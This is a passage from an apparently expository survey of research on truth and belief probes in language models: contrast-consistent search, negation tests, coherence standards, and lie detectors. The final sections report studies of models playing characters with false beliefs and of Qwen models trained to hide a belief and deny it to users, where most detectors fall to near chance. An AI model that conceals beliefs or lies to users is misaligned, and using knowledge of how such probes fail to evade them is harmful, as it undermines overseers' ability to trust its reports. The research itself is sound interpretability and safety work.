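| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to rule out undecided probes, but it matters more than the consistency loss that the method is named after. Schouten and Bloem tested whether ruling out undecided probes was all it did. They fixed the length of the probe's direction and excluded directions in which the activations don't vary, so that a probe trained on consistency alone couldn't become undecided in the obvious ways. These probes still reached only 58% to 74% accuracy.

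Their explanation is that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions in which activations vary a lot, because scores far from zero are easiest to get there. Where activations hardly vary, all scores are close to zero and all probabilities are close to 0.5, so any pair sums to about one and its consistency is uninformative. The trained probes fit this account. On film reviews, probes trained only on confidence had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance, while those trained only on consistency had almost no component along the leading directions.

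This complicates the calculation about "not", which relies on the consistency loss to rule out t_P. If t_P is much longer than t_G, the confidence loss will push the probe towards t_P during training, and it is unclear how reliably the consistency loss would prevent this. The 99% on cities doesn't resolve this, since contrast pairs for CCS often differ in the answer rather than by a negation, as in "grass is green" and "grass is blue".

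### CCS as an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem argue that consistency should be relative. Along a good direction, the sum of the paired activations should vary little compared with the activations themselves. For a direction w of length one, their main version measures this as a difference, which simplifies neatly:

Σ [w · (a⁺ + a⁻)]² − Σ [(w · a⁺)² + (w · a⁻)²] = 2 Σ (w · a⁺)(w · a⁻)

The sums run over all pairs. The right-hand side is most negative when the two members of each pair have large scores with opposite signs. Finding the direction that minimises an expression of this kind is an eigenvalue problem, which standard linear algebra solves exactly, without a random starting point. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues had earlier built a loss from the midpoint and displacement of each pair, in effect its sum and difference.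 One setting of this loss gave almost the same probe as CCS, and another seemed to give a slightly more accurate one.

The eigenproblem removes the worry about the confidence loss, at least on paper. In the two-direction model, the product of the two scores is the same for every pair:

(w · a⁺)(w · a⁻) = (w · t_P)² − (w · t_G)²

If t_G and t_P are orthogonal, this is lowest when w points along t_G, however long t_P is. Schouten and Bloem's three-direction result, described earlier, shows that this layer contains a t_G for the method to find.

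The new method matched CCS almost exactly where CCS was stable, and otherwise scored between CCS's best and worst runs. It clearly improved on the principal-component shortcut, scoring 99% on the cities dataset with activations from the full stop, while the shortcut scored 51%. The second principal component scored 97%, so the differences between paired activations did contain information about truth, but they varied more along a direction unrelated to it.

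The solution also ranks all the other directions, which can reveal why CCS fails. On COPA, two directions stood out. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores on the first and found that it tracked sentiment. For example, after "The host served dinner to his guests", it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second direction picked the plausible answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs. On RTE, the second principal component reached 68% accuracy, although CCS was near chance. Choosing components by their accuracy on labelled data overstates how well they perform, but CCS seems to have failed on these datasets partly because another feature was stronger, and not because the model had no relevant information.

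Canavan and colleagues produced this kind of failure deliberately. For each maths problem, they randomly chose one of two solutions to alter, then tested whether CCS and other methods could identify the correct solution. For most methods, writing one solution in a different tense changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points and adding punctuation changed it by less than 5, but stating that a character agreed with one solution lowered it by more than 10. With prompts about whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

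### Checking both kinds of denial

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* pairs a harmful statement, such as a stereotype, with a safe one, which is either its negation or a rephrased opposite. It appends "Yes" and "No" to each statement and trains an ordinary CCS probe on the answers. It then checks whether the probe's scores reverse between the two statements as well as between "Yes" and "No", since the CCS loss only requires the reversal between answers.

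One of the study's two measures is the contradiction index:

p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The first row of the table comes from the study, and the other two are invented.

| Probe | Safe, Yes | Safe, No | Harmful, Yes | Harmful, No | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| handles "not" | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
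| ignores "not" | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The other measure, polar consistency, compares accepting one statement with rejecting the other:

½ [(p(safe, Yes) − p(harmful, No))² + (p(safe, No) − p(harmful, Yes))²]

The result is negative if the statement the probe favors changes with the answer. Small positive values are good, but a probe that favors neither statement scores 0, so the measure means little without the contradiction index and the accuracy.

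As a control, the study replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average and polar consistency by 0.27. Switching between negated and rephrased pairs changed them by only 0.07 and 0.03. The probes' scores therefore depend on the word "not" and not just on an extra token. Models trained to follow instructions were more accurate and more consistent than their base versions, which fits Laubrock's finding that post-training repairs judgments of negated statements.

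Consistency was still modest. Only 28% of the layers in these larger models separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy. The median contradiction index at that level of accuracy was 0.41, closer to the undecided probe's 0.5 than to 0.17. The probes may have given hesitant scores throughout, or confident scores that did not reverse with "not" in a minority of pairs.

The labels in this study are also "safe" and "harmful" rather than "true" and "false". A probe could separate a stereotype from its negation by how acceptable each is to say, and its scores would reverse just as they would if it tracked truth. Running the same four-way test on statements about cities would avoid this problem, because "Paris is in Spain" is false but not offensive.

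## Does passing the negation test show that a probe reads belief?

Passing the negation test does not show that a probe reads belief, because many other features can also reverse between a statement and its negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the losses that CCS uses to look for belief.

### Any feature can satisfy the negation constraint

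Take an irrelevant feature, such as whether a city's name has five letters. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe that gives the affirmative statement a probability of h and its negation a probability of 1 − h:

| Affirmative statement | h | Probability, affirmative | Probability, negated | CCS loss | Right about the city? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
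| Tokyo is in Spain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Rome is in Italy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Chicago is in Canada | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |

The probe assigns a probability of one to one statement in each pair and zero to the other, so its loss is zero, the lowest possible. But its output depends only on a letter count, and it is right half the time.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that we can reverse any probe's verdicts on any pairs we choose without changing the loss. Suppose a probe gives a pair the probabilities 0.95 and 0.10. Subtracting each from 1 reverses the verdict and gives 0.05 and 0.90. Both sums differ from 1 by 0.05. The original confidence loss treats the two cases slightly differently because it only rewards probabilities near 0, so Farquhar and colleagues used a symmetric version that also rewards probabilities near 1.

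The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. The letter-counting probe outputs the XOR of the feature and polarity, which a linear probe can't compute by itself. A linear probe can therefore satisfy the constraint for a feature only if the model has already combined that feature with polarity.

Passing the negation test rules out many features other than belief, but perhaps not enough to show that a probe reads belief. Marks's experiment with "Alice" and "not" suggests that models combine some irrelevant features with negation. A linear probe with thousands of weights can also fit almost any labelling of a few hundred training pairs, although a labelling learned this way wouldn't carry over to new pairs.

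### What the probes found in practice

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS finds prominent but irrelevant features. They mainly used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and pairs of texts in which one called a film review "positive" and the other called the same review "negative". The two texts differed in this word, so the experiments didn't test "not".

In one experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of both texts in half of the pairs and "Shed" in the other half. CCS and two other methods that use no labels fell to about 50% accuracy on whether the review was positive. The other two methods separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Many of the CCS probes did too, some perfectly, although the probes differed only in their random starting points.

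Both texts in a pair end with the same added word, so that word alone can't give them opposite scores. The linear probes must have used a combination of the added word and the answer. Such a combination may be unusually easy to find here, because the probes read the activation at the added word, and "positive" may affect that activation differently when the word is "Banana" than when it is "Shed".

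In a more realistic experiment, the prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer word. The prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers, so the answer that matched hers was probably also the more likely text.

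In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and deliberately mislabeling companies because she dislikes capitalism. It never stated her opinion about the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. The other methods mostly stayed accurate. Logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers.

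The team was more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment, and 70% confident of the same for label-free consistency methods in general. They also looked for cases where CCS picks up the mistaken beliefs of political groups, but mostly found inconsistent and inaccurate probes. Most team members still thought the underlying idea was 90–95% likely to be true, so their confidence rests more on the conceptual argument than on these results.

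### Whose belief would the probe read?

The conceptual argument is that a model trained to predict text benefits from representing what the people who wrote the text or appear in it believe. It might have features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and each could satisfy the negation constraint just as well as the model's own beliefs do. Collin Burns, who co-developed CCS, suggested there would be only a few such features, so researchers could check each one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many.

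Some evidence supports the premise that models represent other people's beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that linear probes could read beliefs from a model's attention heads. Many heads mainly encoded the beliefs of an "oracle", but a distinct subset encoded the beliefs of both agents in the test.

The team said they would change their minds if they saw evidence that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied a related question in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. If a prompt says that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue, capable models answer "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup. The models apparently keep both colours in the same format, in what the researchers call a shared slot, and a separate router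 selects the colour that answers the question. Swapping the slot's contents between belief and reality moved the answer 87% to 95% of the way in three models, according to the researchers' page about the work.

A probe that reads only the slot couldn't distinguish Anna's belief from reality, though one that also reads the router might. But both colours come from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how a model stores facts it learned in training.

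### What the constraint can still rule out

The best reply to Farquhar and colleagues is that the constraint can be useful even if it doesn't identify belief on its own. If a model is sure that Paris is in France, a probe that reads its beliefs should accept that statement and reject its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann used this reasoning to show that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers weren't reading belief, although their high accuracy on affirmative statements had looked like evidence that they were. The constraint also rules out a probe that reads only t_P, if the pairs contain "not".

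I think this reply succeeds, with one qualification. People can hold inconsistent beliefs, and perhaps models can too. If a model represents both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, an accurate belief probe will fail the test. So failure counts against the probe only when we have other evidence that the model handles the negation, such as correct answers to questions about the same statement.

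### Which standards of belief does negation test?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, proposes four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Requirement | What it means | How negation bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things the model should know | Negated statements belong in the test set |
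| Coherence | Its verdicts are close to logically consistent, including for rephrased and combined statements | Opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation are part of consistency |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | A direction that reverses with polarity would need two ways of reading |
| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to write | Only interventions on negated statements test this |

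The negation test bears most directly on coherence, which Herrmann and Levinstein consider too weak to identify belief by itself. One of their examples is truth in another possible world. If that world is the setting of a novel, a probe that tracks what is true there could obey every rule of logic and still be wrong about the real world.

Uniformity is mainly about subject matter, but Herrmann and Levinstein treat Marks and Tegmark's separate directions for affirmative and negated city statements as weak evidence against it. The later discovery of t_G, a single direction that works for both kinds of statement in some layers, weakens that evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein also allow for a more complicated kind of uniformity, in which researchers know which layer to read for each type of sentence.

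To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain. If shifting its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the model probably relies on that representation. Marks and Tegmark's interventions didn't test for this reliance with negated statements. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) takes no position on belief, but its account of representation also includes a role in producing behaviour.

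The use requirement is hard to test because a model's output depends on more than its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model trying to deceive someone would also benefit from true beliefs, but it would write different things than an honest model would.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested linear probes against all four requirements. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour. Training on diverse data produced directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard think the results support attributing attitudes such as belief to models under some philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism.

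### Do truth probes respond coherently to premises?

A probe's scores should also be coherent across related statements. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe's score for a hypothesis changes sensibly when a premise comes before it. For example, the premise "December is during the winter for New York" supports the hypothesis that New York's days are shortest in December.

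They varied negation by calling a quoted statement "correct" or "incorrect" rather than inserting "not". "Four children are not playing in some water" still suggests that there are four children, whereas calling "Four children are playing in some water" incorrect leaves that open. The results may therefore not apply to "not" inside a sentence.

The table shows average probabilities from logistic-regression probes on Llama-2-7B, at the layer where each probe was most accurate. Without a premise, the average was about 0.5 in every row. The science hypotheses come from school exam questions, and the picture hypotheses describe images the model can't see.

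| Hypotheses | Premises in probe training? | Supported, premise affirmed | Supported, premise denied | Contradicted, premise affirmed | Contradicted, premise denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | no | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Science | yes | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Pictures | no | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Pictures | yes | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Schouten and colleagues consider two responses coherent. A model that accepts the text as true shouldn't assign a hypothesis a higher probability after reading that a supporting premise is incorrect. A model that relies on its own knowledge of the premise should ignore whether the text affirms or denies it. In the science results, denying a supporting premise still raised the hypothesis's probability, but by less than affirming it did. A model that relies partly on the text could produce this intermediate pattern.

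The result in the third row is harder to defend, because denying a supporting premise raised the probability more than affirming it did. Some of the labels can be inferred from the wording of the picture hypotheses, and Schouten and colleagues think the probe partly relied on this.

Irrelevant text also affected the scores. For the probes in the table trained without premises, an unrelated premise or one made of random characters moved the score about as much as the real premise did. For those trained with premises, it moved the score about half as much as the real one. These figures are averages of ratios, so examples in which the real premise had little effect can inflate them, but the ratios should have been close to zero.

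Schouten and colleagues conclude that the models showed only limited coherence, and that it would be misleading to call the output of current truth probes "belief". They acknowledge that the problem could lie in the probes or in the models. Several kinds of probe had similar problems, and earlier tests found that irrelevant text also distracts models when they answer questions, so the cause is probably at least partly in the models.

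### Do truth directions affect inference?

Schouten and colleagues tested whether the truth directions play a part in inference by intervening on the premise and measuring the effect on the hypothesis. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards falsehood. The probability of supported hypotheses fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of contradicted hypotheses rose.

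The two kinds of hypothesis moved in opposite directions, whereas they should have moved in the same direction if attention had simply copied the shift from the premise. The model seems to have combined the altered premise with its relation to the hypothesis, which supports Schouten and colleagues' conclusion that truth directions mediate inference. But they measured the result with the same direction they had used to intervene, so the experiment shows an effect on later activations, not on what the model writes. The effect was also smaller with directions from logistic regression than with those from mass-mean probing.

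### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe that can only label statements true or false has no suitable label for a statement whose truth the model doesn't know. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tests this with invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Existing probes often confidently labelled such statements true or false. The study groups the classifier from *Truth is Universal* with these two-label methods, so adding a polarity direction doesn't solve the problem.

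Each of the study's three datasets contains affirmative and negated versions of true, false and undetermined statements. The study argues that a model may have support for neither a statement nor its negation, in which case the two degrees of support need not sum to one.

CCS would penalise a probe whose scores reflected this. If a probe gave both "Staakess is in Marbate" and its negation a score of 0.1, the loss would be 0.65. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 would reduce the loss to 0.0025. A probe can therefore do very well on the negation constraint by giving confident scores to statements about things the model has never encountered.

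Even if "Staakess is not in Marbate" is true because neither place exists, the model may not have learned that they don't exist, and a belief probe should report the model's uncertainty. A score near 0.5 wouldn't be enough to show that uncertainty, because it could also mean that the probe can't read the activation.

The study's method trains separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", then returns a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. It found a distinct signal for "neither" in the models. When the statements use invented names, though, that signal could partly reflect unfamiliar words. Statements about real places whose location the model never learned would better test whether the model represents its own ignorance.

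### Models playing characters with false beliefs

A character's beliefs can obey the rules of negation just as well as the model's own. Suppose a model plays someone who thinks the Earth is flat. The table compares an invented probe that reads the truth with one that reads the character's belief:

| Statement | Truth | Character's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth is round | +2 | −2 |
| The Earth is not round | −2 | +2 |
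| The Earth is flat | −2 | +2 |
| The Earth is not flat | +2 | −2 |

Both probes reverse their scores whenever "not" appears, so no negation test can tell them apart.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested which of the two real probes follow. Three models, from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, played 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. The dataset contains 8,916 responses, half from these characters and half from the same models as ordinary assistants.

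The researchers define a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. To check this, they sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions the assistant answered correctly. They chose this practical definition because a false answer can harm users whether or not the model is playing a role. The definition doesn't settle whether the model believes what its character says.

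Many of the eight existing probes failed to separate true from false responses, especially when both followed the same character prompt. That version of the test matters because otherwise a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues then built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more likely than the right one.
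- **A character's belief:** The prompt says that a character privately holds a false belief but doesn't tell the model to express it.
- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe must score "(13)" above "[11]".

Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe passed all three and did best overall on the character responses. Its training data included simple facts with answers that conflict with instructions, so the existing probes' failures seem to come at least partly from their training data and not from a lack of information in the activations.

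The character dataset balances questions whose correct answer is "yes" with those whose correct answer is "no". The assistant and the character also contradict each other, but their responses differ in much more than a "not". Von Klinski and colleagues therefore didn't vary negation in a controlled way, and their results don't show how well a probe that handles negation would do. Giving the four Earth statements to a model in character and scoring them with a probe along t_G would test that directly.

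### Models trained to hide a belief

The detectors that matter most for safety would have to work on models that conceal their beliefs. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to do this. For example, some assume the user is female. They use the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked.

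A model trained to give false answers may come to believe them, or may repeat them without any belief either way. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of hidden beliefs in seven earlier families of such models. So they used models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and checked that the hidden belief appeared in that reasoning and influenced the models' behavior on new tasks.

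They compared four detectors using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers. When prompts told ordinary models to lie, the median scores of two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to hide a belief, these scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The best of the three was a probe that reads the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it lied.

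The experiment didn't vary negation. In the gender test, both the lies and the honest answers to control questions, such as whether the model knew the user's hair colour, were denials. This is a sensible control, because a probe can't succeed just by detecting a denial. But the drop in accuracy is evidence about the move from prompted to trained lying, not about whether the probes can process "not".

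A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues caution that it scored this well partly because they had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Any such test has a similar problem, since researchers can verify a hidden belief only if they already have some way to detect it.
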